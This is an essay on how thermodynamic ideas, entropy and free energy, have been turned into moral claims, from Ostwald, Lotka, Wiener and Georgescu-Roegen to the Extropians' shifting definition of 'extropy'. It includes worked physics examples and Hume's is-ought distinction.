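# Thermodynamic and entropy metaphors from Extropy to effective accelerationism

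## Entropy, free energy and the step from fact to value

Thermodynamics is the physics of heat, work and the conversion of energy from one form into another. Two movements that champion new technology have borrowed its vocabulary, to opposite effect. In 1988 a group of Californian transhumanists, people who want technology to carry human beings past their biological limits, named what they valued "extropy", a play on "entropy". The Observer (1995) described them as "devoted to fighting entropy", though Max More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, called the word only a metaphor. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online in 2022 and favours faster technological growth, above all in artificial intelligence. One of its early texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, makes the literal physical claim that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts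 it into more entropy, and says that people should help this process along.

### Counting arrangements

If a box holds four gas molecules, there is one way for all four to be in the left half and six ways for two to be in each half, because any two of the four can be on the left. With 100 molecules, there is still only one way for all of them to be on the left, but there are about 10²⁹ ways to split them evenly. An observer outside the box can measure the split, or in practice the pressure and temperature, but cannot tell which of the many possible arrangements the molecules are in.

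Entropy is a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can measure of a system. Ludwig Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century Austrian physicist, gave the statistical explanation, which physicists now write as

S = k ln Ω

Here Ω is the number of arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Kelvins are degrees above absolute zero, so 300 K is a warm room.) The logarithm makes entropies add. Two boxes side by side have Ω₁ × Ω₂ arrangements between them, so their combined entropy is S₁ + S₂. We can count arrangements of energy as well as positions. Kleidon (2020), in *Understanding the Earth as a whole system*, counts the ways small packets of energy can be spread over atoms, molecules and light, which is more useful for a planet.

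Suppose all 100 molecules start on the left and then wander at random. They soon reach a nearly even split and practically never all return, since the chance of finding them all on the left at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰. A real box holds vastly more molecules, so the chance is far smaller. Under the second law of thermodynamics, which generalizes this point, the total entropy of an isolated system (one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings) does not decrease. One part of the system can lose entropy as long as the rest gains at least as much.

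### Free energy

Energy is conserved, so strictly speaking nobody uses it up. What people do use up is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature:

F = U − TS

U is the system's internal energy in joules, T its temperature in kelvins and S its entropy in joules per kelvin. At a fixed temperature, the drop in F during a change is the most work that anyone can get out of it. Lineweaver and Egan, in an appendix to *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010), compare U to money in the bank and TS to the fee for withdrawing it. (F is the Helmholtz free energy. Chemists usually prefer a close relative, the Gibbs free energy, G = U − TS + pV, which suits reactions at constant pressure.)

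If one mole of an ideal gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, expands at 300 K from the left half of the box to fill the whole box, each molecule has twice as much room as before. Ω therefore doubles once for every molecule, and the entropy rises by Nk ln 2, which is 5.76 J/K. The internal energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, so U does not change, and F falls by 300 × 5.76, or about 1,730 joules. If the gas expands against a piston, slowly enough to draw in heat from the room as it goes, it can do that much work, enough to lift a 70 kg person two and a half metres. If someone pulls out the partition instead, the gas fills the box without doing any work, and although its energy is unchanged, it can no longer supply those 1,730 joules of work.

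Entropy production, also called dissipation, is the rate at which a process turns free energy into waste heat and so raises total entropy. Friction and burning petrol both produce entropy. A well-designed engine produces less than a bad one for the same work.

### How living things keep their order

A living body keeps its molecules in a minute fraction of their possible arrangements for decades without breaking the second law. The Earth and its organisms are open systems that take in energy and give it out again, and the law applies only to a total that includes their surroundings. *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics* (Bunn, 2009) gives this standard reply to opponents of evolution who argue that evolution breaks the law because it requires entropy to fall.

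A refrigerator keeps its inside cold, and so at low entropy, by using electricity to move heat into the kitchen, which gains more entropy than the refrigerator's contents lose. When it is unplugged, the inside drifts back to room temperature. A living body also exports entropy as heat. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, which in a room at 300 K amounts to about a third of a joule per kelvin of entropy every second. The free energy in the food a person eats makes this possible.

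The physicist Erwin Schrödinger popularized the idea in *What Is Life?* (1944), where he wrote that an organism feeds on "negative entropy". Physicists later shortened the phrase to negentropy, now the technical term for how far a system's entropy lies below its maximum. The gas in the left half of the box, for instance, has a negentropy of 5.76 J/K, measured against the state in which it fills the box. Multiplying this by the temperature gives the 1,730 joules of free energy. The two quantities are so closely related that, as Lineweaver and Egan recount, Schrödinger conceded to fellow physicists in notes to a later edition that he should have written about free energy instead.

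### The Earth's entropy budget

Boltzmann had already identified the source of the free energy in 1886. He described the struggle for existence as a struggle for entropy, which becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. He had the sign wrong and should have said negative entropy.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night and over the whole globe, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in all. It radiates the same power back to space, or its temperature would climb. The sunlight arrives with the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K. The outgoing infrared leaves at about 255 K. A flow of heat carries entropy equal to its energy divided by its temperature, so each second:

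- entropy in: 1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 5,800 ≈ 0.2 × 10¹⁴ J/K
- entropy out: 1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 255 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁴ J/K

The difference, about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J/K, is the entropy that the Earth produces every second. Bunn gets 4 × 10¹⁴ because he rounds the Earth's temperature to 300 K and drops the small solar term. A typical photon's energy is proportional to the temperature of its source, so the Earth, being cooler than the Sun, must emit more and weaker photons to release the same energy it receives. The ratio of the two temperatures is a little under 23. Kleidon gives about 22 photons out for each one in, and Lineweaver and Egan round the ratio to 20.

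This arithmetic treats sunlight like heat conducted through a wall. Under Max Planck's formula for radiation, light carries a third more entropy. *A non-linear irreversible thermodynamic perspective on organic pigment proliferation and biological evolution* (2013) uses this formula to calculate the Earth's entropy production as 1.196 watts per square metre per kelvin, against 0.89 by the simpler method. The planetary total then comes to about 6 × 10¹⁴ J/K per second, which leaves the orders of magnitude unchanged.

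A more serious confusion is about the Earth's own entropy. *Physical basis of sustainable development* (2016) subtracts the entropy leaving the Earth from the entropy arriving, gets a negative number and concludes that the Earth's entropy is decreasing. This leaves out the entropy produced on the planet by winds, ocean currents, organisms and heat conduction through the soil. If the Earth stopped exporting entropy, its order would decay. By Lineweaver and Egan's accounting, the planet produces exactly as much entropy as it exports, so its own entropy stays low and constant.

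Life's share of this budget is tiny. The physicist Daniel Styer estimated how fast evolution lowers entropy by supposing that each organism is 1,000 times less probable than its ancestor a century earlier. Bunn thought this figure far too low, because just assembling the proteins of one bacterium from loose amino acids over four billion years would need a factor of about 10²⁵ per century. He instead calculated an upper limit by comparing a dead Earth, where every atom of today's living matter floats in the atmosphere as simple gas, with a living Earth whose biomass has no entropy at all. The difference is at most 10⁴⁴ k, which absorbed sunlight produces in less than a year. *Evolution and Earth's Entropy* (2010) spreads such a reduction over the planet's 4.5 billion years and gets about 10⁴ J/K per second, about ten orders of magnitude below the total.

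Similarly, far more free energy is available than anything captures. An ideal engine between the two temperatures could turn about 95 per cent of the absorbed sunlight into work, or 228 watts per square metre. According to Kleidon, the motion of the atmosphere takes up less than 1 per cent of incoming sunlight, and photosynthesis converts less than 3 per cent even in well-watered, fertilized fields. Nearly all the rest turns to heat where it lands. None of this requires life. The Moon has neither organisms nor weather, yet it dissipates free energy as heat flows from sunlit ground near 350 K to shadow near 150 K. A square metre of the Moon produces roughly as much entropy per second as a square metre of the Earth.

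### Heat death and the Kardashev scale

If the universe is an isolated system, its entropy must rise towards a maximum, if one exists. At that maximum no free energy remains, so every process that needs it, including life, stops. Physicists call this state heat death. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, introduced the idea in the early 1850s.

Heat death is a long way off. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* puts the present entropy of the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k, most of it in supermassive black holes, and one theoretical ceiling at around 10¹²³ k. If the ceiling is finite, the universe should eventually reach heat death or approach it without end. These numbers depend on the entropy of gravitating matter, which physicists understand less well than the entropy of a gas. Where gravity dominates, smoothly spread matter has low entropy and clumping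 raises the total, provided one counts the heat and debris that the collapse throws off, so the common picture of entropy as spreading out is misleading there. Lineweaver and Egan trace all free energy, including sunlight, back to the smoothness of matter in the early universe.

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 while estimating, as *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) recounts, how strong a radio transmitter an extraterrestrial civilization could run. His Type I used 4 × 10¹² watts, his figure for humanity at the time. Type II used the output of the Sun, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of a hundred billion Suns. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly and filled in the gaps with a formula:

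K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Type I now means 10¹⁶ watts, Type II 10²⁶ and Type III 10³⁶, and each tenth of a point is a factor of ten. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that world energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, up 1.7 per cent on the year before. That is an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which has a logarithm of 13.28, so K = 0.73. Type I requires about 530 times as much power, which would take some 370 years to reach at 1.7 per cent growth a year. Humans now use about one six-thousandth as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight.

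The formula's only variable is P, the power used, so a civilization that burned its fuel for no purpose would score the same as one that used the same amount of power to run hospitals. *Starry Messages* (2010) applies the formula to smaller scales, rating a town of 10,000 people, at 100 watts per person, as Type 0 and several thousand fleas as Type −I.

### From "is" to "ought"

The claims so far have been statements or estimates of fact. The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals tend to begin with statements about what is and then move, without saying so, to statements about what ought to be. He asked for an explanation of this change, because "ought" expresses something the earlier statements did not contain. The usual modern version of his point is that premises that only describe the world do not logically entail a conclusion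 about what anyone should do.

Suppose someone reasons, "The last bus leaves at eight, so you ought to leave the party now." The advice follows from the timetable only with a further premise, that you ought to catch the last bus. A premise like this, which links a fact to what ought to be done, is called a bridge premise. People leave bridge premises unspoken when everyone present accepts them, which is usually harmless. But if you have decided to stay the night, the bus still leaves at eight, while the bridge premise is false and the advice fails.

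Facts still matter to ethics despite Hume's gap. Advice to catch a particular train is wrong if the timetable has changed, however much you want to get home. An argument of this kind can therefore fail in its account of the world or in its bridge premise, the claim that connects the facts to what people should do, and checking one does not check the other. The choice of bridge premise matters a great deal in arguments from the second law, because the same physics is compatible with very different ones. People who agree on every number in the Earth's entropy budget can treat rising entropy as a direction to follow, if they think people should further whatever the universe tends towards, or as a reason to resist, if they think people should protect order while it lasts.

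## Moral lessons drawn from the second law before 1988

Both attitudes to rising entropy are much older than Extropy or effective accelerationism. Between 1912 and 1980, a chemist, a mathematician, an ecologist and two critics of economic growth drew advice on how to live from thermodynamics, but their advice conflicted.

### Ostwald's rule against waste

In 1912 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald published the essay collection *Der energetische Imperativ* (The Energetic Imperative). Its rule was "do not waste energy, use it". Strictly, the rule is about the loss of free energy, since energy is conserved. Ostwald had won the Nobel Prize three years earlier and led a school called energetics, which held that energy, rather than matter, was the basic stuff of the world.

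By Ostwald's later account, he first compared the dissipation of energy to the unforgivable sin more or less as a game. He took the idea seriously once he decided that all cultural activity is an attempt to limit this dissipation in nature so that people can use the energy for their own purposes. Value in his argument comes from those purposes, so an engine that turns 40 per cent of its fuel into motion is better than one that turns 20 per cent, provided that somebody wants the motion.

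Ostwald applied the rule widely. He campaigned for standard paper sizes and an international language because odd-sized books and translation took effort that people could use for something else. The encyclopedia entry *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)* recounts that before 1914 he also opposed war as a waste of energy. During the First World War he defended German nationalism, arguing that the German state was the highest form of society yet to evolve because it was so well organized and wasted so little. He kept the same physics and the same imperative but changed his mind about what the energy was for, which a rule against waste does not determine.

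Ostwald wanted his principle to replace Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Kant's rule is meant to bind people whatever their aims, but nobody can tell whether energy is wasted without knowing the aim. The sociologist Max Weber had raised a related difficulty in 1909, in a hostile review of Ostwald's earlier work on energy and culture. He pointed out that a power loom may use more energy than a hand loom to make the same cloth, once one counts the coal. Manufacturers prefer the power loom because it is cheaper, so the history of industry fits poorly with a theory that defines progress as getting more out of each unit of energy.

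### Lotka's energy flow

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka, now best known for his equations describing predators and prey, proposed a principle that seems to favour using more energy. He started from Boltzmann's remark that living things compete for available energy. Lotka's term "available energy" is close in meaning to free energy. *What did Lotka really say?* and *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* both equate it with what engineers now call exergy, the most work a source can do as it comes into balance with its surroundings.

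Organisms that are better at capturing this energy and using it to help their species survive will become more numerous. If every source is in use, they can gain energy only by taking it from competitors, and the total flow through the living world stays the same. But if some sources are untapped, a species that can reach them will multiply without taking energy from the others, and the total will rise.

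Lotka added that the energy flow can rise even where the amount of living matter is fixed, because the matter can circulate faster. The United States at that time grew food containing 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories a year, enough for about 105 million people. If farmers made crops grow twice as fast and took two harvests a year instead of one, the fields would hold no more plant matter at any moment, but the land could feed twice as many people, and the energy flowing through the people and their crops would double. Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to make the energy flow through the living system as large as its constraints allow.

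He called it improper to infer at once that evolution maximizes energy flow, because selection can only act on the types that variation produces, and in 1922 biologists knew little about how those types arose. He still thought it probable that suitable types would turn up sooner or later. He also admitted that he had yet to establish what "compatible with the constraints" meant, which is a large gap because almost any outcome is a maximum under some set of constraints.

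Later readers have been less cautious. Luís Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, a modern commentary on the paper, writes that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". But Lotka's argument also depends on organisms that reproduce, vary and compete, and he said a few years later that he had drawn information from the survival of the fittest that he could not get from thermodynamics alone.

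While Lotka was preparing the paper, he received a book by James Johnstone, who had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that life slows the increase of entropy. Johnstone argued that plants store sunlight that would otherwise turn straight into heat, and that selection weeds out animals that waste their energy. Lotka replied that the first animals in a world of plants must have sped up dissipation by consuming the energy the plants had stored. He said Johnstone would have to show that plants and animals together had evolved towards dissipating less.

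Lotka nevertheless thought the two views were compatible. Where the energy supply is limited, the most economical organism has the advantage. Where the supply can expand, economy still helps, but between two equally economical species, the one better at finding new sources will win. Selection can thus reward either Ostwald's thrift or rapid expansion, depending on how much energy is unused.

In his 1922 paper, Lotka asked whether humans, by speeding up the circulation of matter through living things, had been unconsciously obeying a law of nature, and answered that they probably had. He was describing what people had done and drew no moral from it. In 1925, at the end of a longer book, he went further. He wrote that nobody could prove or disprove that nature had a purpose, so people were free to believe in one and adopt it as their own. Extending an idea from Herbert Spencer's evolutionary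 ethics, he argued that a race whose desires all ran against nature could not last, and that harmony with nature was the best guarantee of survival.

Lotka's advice rests on the value of survival, which he left readers free to accept or reject. He described the purpose as unity with nature and did not equate it with a greater flow of energy. His advice is also hard to act on, because people learn which desires suited nature only by seeing who survives.

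The American ecologist Howard Odum drew a more definite lesson. He developed Lotka's idea into what he called the maximum power principle, and in *Environment, Power, and Society* (1971) he offered ten commandments for an "energy ethic". The first forbids wasting potential energy, and the second tells people to judge what is right by the part it plays in the survival of their system. The second commandment is a bridge premise stated in full, which is rare in this literature. An obvious objection is that a cruel regime can survive for a very long time, and its cruelty may help it survive. Odum combined the maximum power principle with a forecast that the supply of cheap energy would stop expanding, so his last commandment favors stability over growth.

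### Wiener's islands of order

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he treated the running down of the universe as the background to his whole subject. He wrote that the universe as a whole and all closed systems within it, by which he meant isolated ones, tend towards disorder. But organization increases for a time in "local enclaves", where life is found.

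Wiener held that machines can add to this local order, though their own organization is crude beside that of a living thing. He was interested in feedback, in which a device measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. A thermostat, for example, detects that a room is cooling and turns the heating on, which keeps the room within a degree or two of its target instead of letting it drift towards the temperature outside. Wiener would have said that words such as "life" and "purpose" are too imprecise for science to settle whether such a machine is alive.

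In the preface to the revised edition of 1954, Wiener said that one could call the element of chance and disorder in the world evil without straining language too far. He meant evil as St Augustine understood it, as something missing. The Manichaeans, followers of a religion founded in third-century Persia to which Augustine had once belonged, believed instead in an active power of darkness at war with the good. Wiener argued that disorder has no plan and does not adapt when people find a way round it, so nature is difficult for scientists to investigate but does not try to deceive them.

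Wiener gave his clearest instruction in his autobiography *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), although some readers credit it to the earlier book. He wrote, "Our main obligation is to establish arbitrary enclaves of order and system." He did not expect the enclaves to last, and he thought no victory could be greater than to have existed at all. Lotka had recommended harmony with nature, but Wiener called the attempt to build order an act of insolence against it.

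By calling the enclaves "arbitrary", Wiener concedes that the second law does not determine which ones are worth building. A perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy, but that does not make it a moral achievement. Wiener did not admire order for its own sake. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he attacked the fascist ideal of a state run like an ant colony, arguing that it wastes the human capacity to learn. An ant colony is highly organized, so his objection must rest on something other than entropy.

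Wiener was also unusually open that physics does not settle whether the second law is gloomy. He wrote that the answer depends on how much importance we give to the universe at large and how much to the islands of falling entropy within it. A person who cares about the islands can accept the physics and still be fairly optimistic about the next few billion years.

### Georgescu-Roegen and Rifkin on economic growth

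The Romanian-American economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave the law a much more restrictive reading in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). He argued that the physical side of an economy runs one way, taking in coal, ore and other low-entropy resources and giving out heat and rubbish, whereas economics textbooks showed goods and money circulating between households and firms. He said that an economy's real product is the enjoyment of life, not waste, and that producing it requires using up low entropy.

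Since the stock of fuel and ore in the ground is finite, whatever one generation uses is lost to later ones. Georgescu-Roegen wrote that every Cadillac built today means fewer human lives in the future, because the same materials could have gone into ploughs. In *Energy and Economic Myths* (1975), he concluded that even constant production was too much and that a declining economy was the most desirable. He proposed that countries stop making weapons, make repairable goods, and reduce the world's population to a level that organic farming could feed. He also wanted people to escape the "circumdrome of the shaving machine", in which a man shaves faster to have more time to work on a machine that will let him shave faster still.

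The physics holds whether or not humanity adopts this programme, which also needs the premise that people not yet born have a strong claim on those alive now. Georgescu-Roegen was aware of this need, and later proposed the commandment "love thy species as thyself". He ended the 1975 essay by allowing that humanity may choose otherwise. Perhaps our destiny is a short, exciting and extravagant life, he wrote, and we should leave the Earth to the amoebas, which have no spiritual ambitions.

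Jeremy Rifkin, an American activist, brought these ideas to a mass audience in *Entropy: A New World View* (1980), written with Ted Howard and with an afterword by Georgescu-Roegen. Rifkin treated the second law as a law of history and argued that it disproved the idea of progress, because each new technology that seems to create order creates more disorder elsewhere. He wanted a smaller population and a decentralized society that used far less energy. In his version of the law, the universe begins with "structure and value" and moves towards "chaos and waste". Entropy is a count of arrangements and does not measure value, so Rifkin had put his moral conclusion into his statement of the law.

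Rifkin summed up his ethics as an ultimate moral imperative to waste as little energy as possible. Ostwald had said almost the same thing in 1912, but he meant it as a programme for science and industry, whereas Rifkin saw industry as the main source of the waste.

### Sunlight and scattered matter

The standard objection to the case for shrinking economies is that the Earth is not an isolated system, so the planet need not run down as total entropy rises. The Earth absorbs as much energy from sunlight in 85 minutes as people used in all of 2025.

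Georgescu-Roegen knew this, and he emphasized the difference between a stock of fuel, which people can burn as fast as they like, and sunlight, which arrives at a rate nobody can change. In the late 1970s he argued that solar collectors were parasites on fossil fuel, because making them took more energy than they would return. That was a reasonable worry about the devices of the time, but solar panels now typically produce as much energy within a few years as it took to make them, and they last for decades.

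His other reply was about matter. Sunlight brings in energy, but hardly any matter enters or leaves the Earth. Physicists call such a system closed, as distinct from isolated. Tyres shed rubber, coins wear thin and iron rusts, and Georgescu-Roegen thought that nobody could ever recover all the scattered atoms. He proposed as a fourth law of thermodynamics that a closed system cannot recycle its matter completely, and so cannot keep doing mechanical work at a constant rate for ever.

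Physicists have not accepted such a law, and the arithmetic of mixing suggests why. The least work needed to pull one atom out of a large mixture is

W = kT ln(1/x)

where x is the fraction of atoms in the mixture that are of the wanted kind. For copper scattered through rock at one atom in a million, at 300 K, this comes to about 540 kilojoules per kilogram, roughly what it takes to bring a litre and a half of water to the boil. Because of the logarithm, making the copper a thousand times rarer raises the minimum by only half.

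In practice, getting that kilogram takes vastly more energy, as well as equipment, because somebody has to dig up and process about 300 tonnes of rock. But no law of physics makes the amount needed infinite. The American physicist and economist Robert Ayres argued in 1999 that a society with enough free energy could keep recycling indefinitely if it also kept a large store of waste to draw on. Living things have reused the same carbon and nitrogen for more than three billion years, mostly using sunlight, with some help from volcanoes.

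Georgescu-Roegen was right that energy use on Earth cannot grow for ever. If it kept growing at its 2025 rate of 1.7 per cent a year, in about 520 years people would be releasing heat as fast as the Earth absorbs it from sunlight. The planet would have to radiate twice as much power as it does now, which would raise its radiating temperature from 255 K to about 303 K, far too hot for us. Today's economy uses one six-thousandth of the power the Earth absorbs from sunlight. Whether it should start shrinking now depends on the climate, the price of copper and what we owe to people in the future, none of which follows from the second law.

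### The instructions compared

| Thinker | Physical claim | Instruction | Bridge premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostwald, 1912 | Dissipated energy can do no more work | Do not waste energy, use it | Human purposes are worth serving |
| Lotka, 1922 | Selection tends to raise the energy flow through life, within constraints | None | None |
| Lotka, 1925 | Desires opposed to nature do not survive | Adopt nature's purpose as your own, if you choose | The human race should survive |
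| Odum, 1971 | Systems that capture and use more power prevail | Avoid waste; prefer stability to growth | Whatever helps your system survive is right |
| Wiener, 1950–56 | Order can grow locally while the universe runs down | Build enclaves of order, knowing they will not last | Some kinds of order are worth having for a while |
| Georgescu-Roegen, 1971–75 | Economies use up low entropy and scatter matter for good | Shrink production and population | Future people have a strong claim on us |
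| Rifkin, 1980 | Every gain in order costs more disorder elsewhere | Use far less energy and technology | Later life matters more than present comfort |

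## Extropy as a name for chosen values, 1988 to 2003

The Extropians wanted more intelligence, longer lives and fewer limits. They called these aims "extropy", a word modeled on "entropy", but did not derive them from the second law of thermodynamics. For the next fifteen years they argued about how much physical meaning the name had.

### Coining the word

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 to write a doctorate on personal identity. There he met Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, and in 1988 they started the magazine Extropy. An email discussion list followed in August 1991. The magazine had published 17 issues by 1996, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of its contents.

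Bell coined the word in January 1988, while talking with More. T0Morrow (1997), a post to the list about its history, recalls that he was researching the information-based interpretation of entropy at the time. On this interpretation, entropy measures what an observer does not know about a system. If each of 100 gas molecules may be in either half of a box, finding out which half each one is in takes 100 yes-or-no questions, so the observer lacks 100 bits of information. An observer who already knows that they are all on the left lacks none of this information. Bell wanted a word for "a movement towards greater information", so he replaced the "en" of entropy with "ex". He took "ex" to mean "out of" and "-tropy" to mean "disorder", although the Greek root of "-tropy" means a turning or transformation. He avoided "negentropy" because it already had a narrow technical meaning.

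Bell was not the first to use the word "extropy", and he did not claim to be. He claimed only that nobody before him had used it to mean what he and More did. José Luis Cordeiro's retrospective, the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, mentions earlier academic uses. A 1967 volume on cryogenics and a 1978 volume on cybernetics had both used "extropy" as an antonym of "entropy".

### "In what units?"

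The sixth issue of the magazine carried a statement of principles, which More kept revising for more than a decade. In July 1996 he posted version 2.6, then the current text, to the mailing list. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", and Extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it.

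Lyle Burkhead, another subscriber, replied the next day, asking "Measure? in what units?" and wondering whether the definition meant anything at all (Burkhead, 1996). Besides a unit, a single measure of eight things needs a way to weigh them against each other. Suppose a country grows richer while its young people give up its smaller languages. Growth has risen and diversity has fallen, and the definition gives no way to tell whether the country now has more or less extropy.

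Burkhead then asked why anyone should want to increase these things, even if it were possible to measure them. He could see the point of more intelligence, vitality and opportunity. But he did not see why people should seek more experience regardless of its kind, or economic growth "no matter what", and he asked why More treated these aims as axioms. He thought that Extropians had put the cart before the horse. Philosophy should first find out what the world is like, he wrote, and only then decide what to do. (Hume would have added that the second step needs a premise about what matters, however well one has done the first.)

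More answered a day later and conceded most of the point about units. He said that when he explained extropy in person, he always made clear that it was not a technical term and not the exact opposite of entropy in thermodynamics or information theory. Some of the things it covered might be measurable, he said, but extropy as a whole was not. He was not attached to the word "measure" and invited better suggestions.

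He had also shortened the list. He dropped "energy" because he had mainly meant personal energy, which "vitality" covered, though he expected Extropian aims, such as travel to the stars, to require ever more physical energy too. He changed "growth" to "personal growth". He dropped "experience" because it was too vague, explaining that he had meant extropic kinds of experience but that saying so would have made the definition partly circular.

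That admission also applies to growth and information. A tumour grows, and a secret police force gathers information. Excluding them from extropy means counting only the right kinds of growth and information, which requires already having a view about which kinds are good. The adjective "personal" in "personal growth" partly excludes the bad kinds, because people normally use the phrase only for changes they approve of.

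More offered few reasons for wanting more extropy. He thought diversity of thinking seemed healthy for people. He had no objection if cultures mixed until every idea was available in every city, since close contact between ideas lets people use each to criticize the others. He would be disturbed if all cultures but one disappeared, unless rational criticism had defeated the rest, which he found unbelievable. This makes diversity valuable mostly as a way to find better ideas. He called Extropianism a set of attitudes and values, not a complete philosophy that could dictate someone's logic or aesthetics.

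Two days after More's reply, Anders Sandberg, then a student in Stockholm and later a researcher on the long-term future at Oxford, raised a different objection. Sandberg (1996) agreed that the wording made extropy sound quantifiable, but thought it was too early to try to quantify it. He wrote that extropy was surely connected with complexity somehow, but that researchers were still struggling to define complexity. Defining it is hard because complexity does not simply rise as entropy falls. When milk first lies in a layer on top of coffee, the cup has low entropy and is simple to describe. As the two mix, they form intricate swirls, and then a uniform brown liquid that has the highest entropy but is simple again. Measuring complexity by negentropy would therefore rank the unmixed layers above the swirls.

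Sandberg also disliked treating extropy as a thing. He argued that intelligence is an ability to think and act in certain ways, not a quantity of "some golden liquid in our brains." Max More had once defined extropy as a process of increasing, but changed the definition after someone complained that extropy should be the thing that increases. Sandberg preferred the process definition because he thought something static could not be extropy. Under that definition, a rich, well-educated society that has stopped improving has no extropy, whereas it has a lot if extropy is the thing that increases.

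### From measure to metaphor

In December 1996 Romana Machado, a software engineer at Apple who had missed the summer's debate, raised the question again after finding two definitions of extropy on Sandberg's website. In *Can we develop a better definition of extropy?*, Machado (1996) preferred the one that called extropy "the collection of forces which oppose entropy", although she thought most people did not know what entropy was. She asked what the definition beginning "a measure of" measured, and in what sort of system. She could see how to measure energy, growth and diversity, but not life, opportunity or experience.

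Information was the awkward item on the list. Engineers measure it with a formula that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th symbol that a source might send, and H is the average information per symbol in bits. A fair coin yields one bit per toss. A coin that always lands heads yields none, because nobody learns anything from watching it. The formula has the same shape as one for the entropy of a gas,

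S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is now the probability of a microscopic arrangement. When all Ω arrangements are equally likely, this becomes Boltzmann's k ln Ω. Shannon called H entropy too. Machado quoted an essay by Michelle Coltart that repeats a well-known story about why. The mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have recommended the name to Shannon on the ground that nobody knows what entropy is, so he would always have the advantage in a debate.

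As Machado noticed, the information in a signal, in the engineering sense, is its entropy. Typing 26 letters and a space at random produces 4.75 bits per character, whereas English prose carries about one bit per letter, since a reader can guess much of what comes next. If the definition of extropy uses "information" in this sense, a page of random typing contributes more extropy than a page of English prose. Bell had meant nearly the opposite, an observer's knowledge of a system, which is greatest when the system's entropy is lowest.

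A little over two hours later, More (1996) replied in *The current definition of "extropy"*, pointing to the wording in Extropy #17, the magazine's last issue, which no longer contained the word "measure". He had removed it because it implied a metric, and he said anyone who wanted a technical term could use "negentropy". He welcomed further tuning but warned against "pseudo-precision". He also had doubts about "personal growth", because "personal" suits a person better than a culture.

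Some subscribers continued to read the word literally. Twelve days later, Michael Lorrey's *DEFINITIONS* (1996) cited a description of entropy as the part of energy that cannot do work. (Strictly, that is TS, temperature times entropy, rather than entropy.) Lorrey inferred that anything wasteful is entropic and that minimizing waste is extropic. He then asked, "can extropy be entropic at times?", because thrift becomes wasteful if people can expand their supply of a resource so cheaply that saving it is no longer worth the cost. Lotka had met the same conflict between economy and expansion in 1922 and answered it for organisms by asking how much energy lay unused. Lorrey could not settle his question with physics because he had switched from physical waste, which is lost free energy, to economic waste, which depends on what people want and what it costs.

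In March 1999 More put a draft explanation on the web that opened by calling extropy a metaphor "loosely related to the idea of negentropy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a founder of AI safety research, sent back an edited version. Yudkowsky (1999) advised him never to start by defining an idea as something it is not. He suggested opening with the values of people who want to overcome human limits through technology, and specified technology to exclude those who hoped to do it with a guru's help. He moved the relation to physics to the end, where he proposed saying that extropy is opposed to "the metaphorical connotations of entropy" and should not be confused with the technical term "negentropy".

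More seems to have accepted at least part of this. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quotes a definition from the Extropians' site that describes extropy in terms of attitudes and values and no longer opens with a reference to negentropy. Yudkowsky's phrase is also more accurate than the usual gloss of extropy as the opposite of entropy. Extropy is a metaphor, and so is the "entropy" it opposes, which in everyday speech suggests decay, stagnation and death rather than the quantity defined in physics.

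### What each definition gave up

| Version | Definition of extropy | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6, January 1996 | "A measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth" | | |
| Extropy #17, 1996 | How much a person or a culture has of "intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity, and [personal] growth" | "Measure", energy, experience | A person or culture that has the extropy |
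| 3.0, 1998 | "The extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement" | Diversity, opportunity, growth | Order, capacity for improvement, systems of any kind |
| 3.11, 2003 | How much a living thing or an organization has of "intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement" | Information, order that serves no function | Drive for improvement |

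When More dropped the word "measure", he gave up any claim to rank two societies by a single number, but he also no longer had to say how much diversity is worth a given amount of growth.

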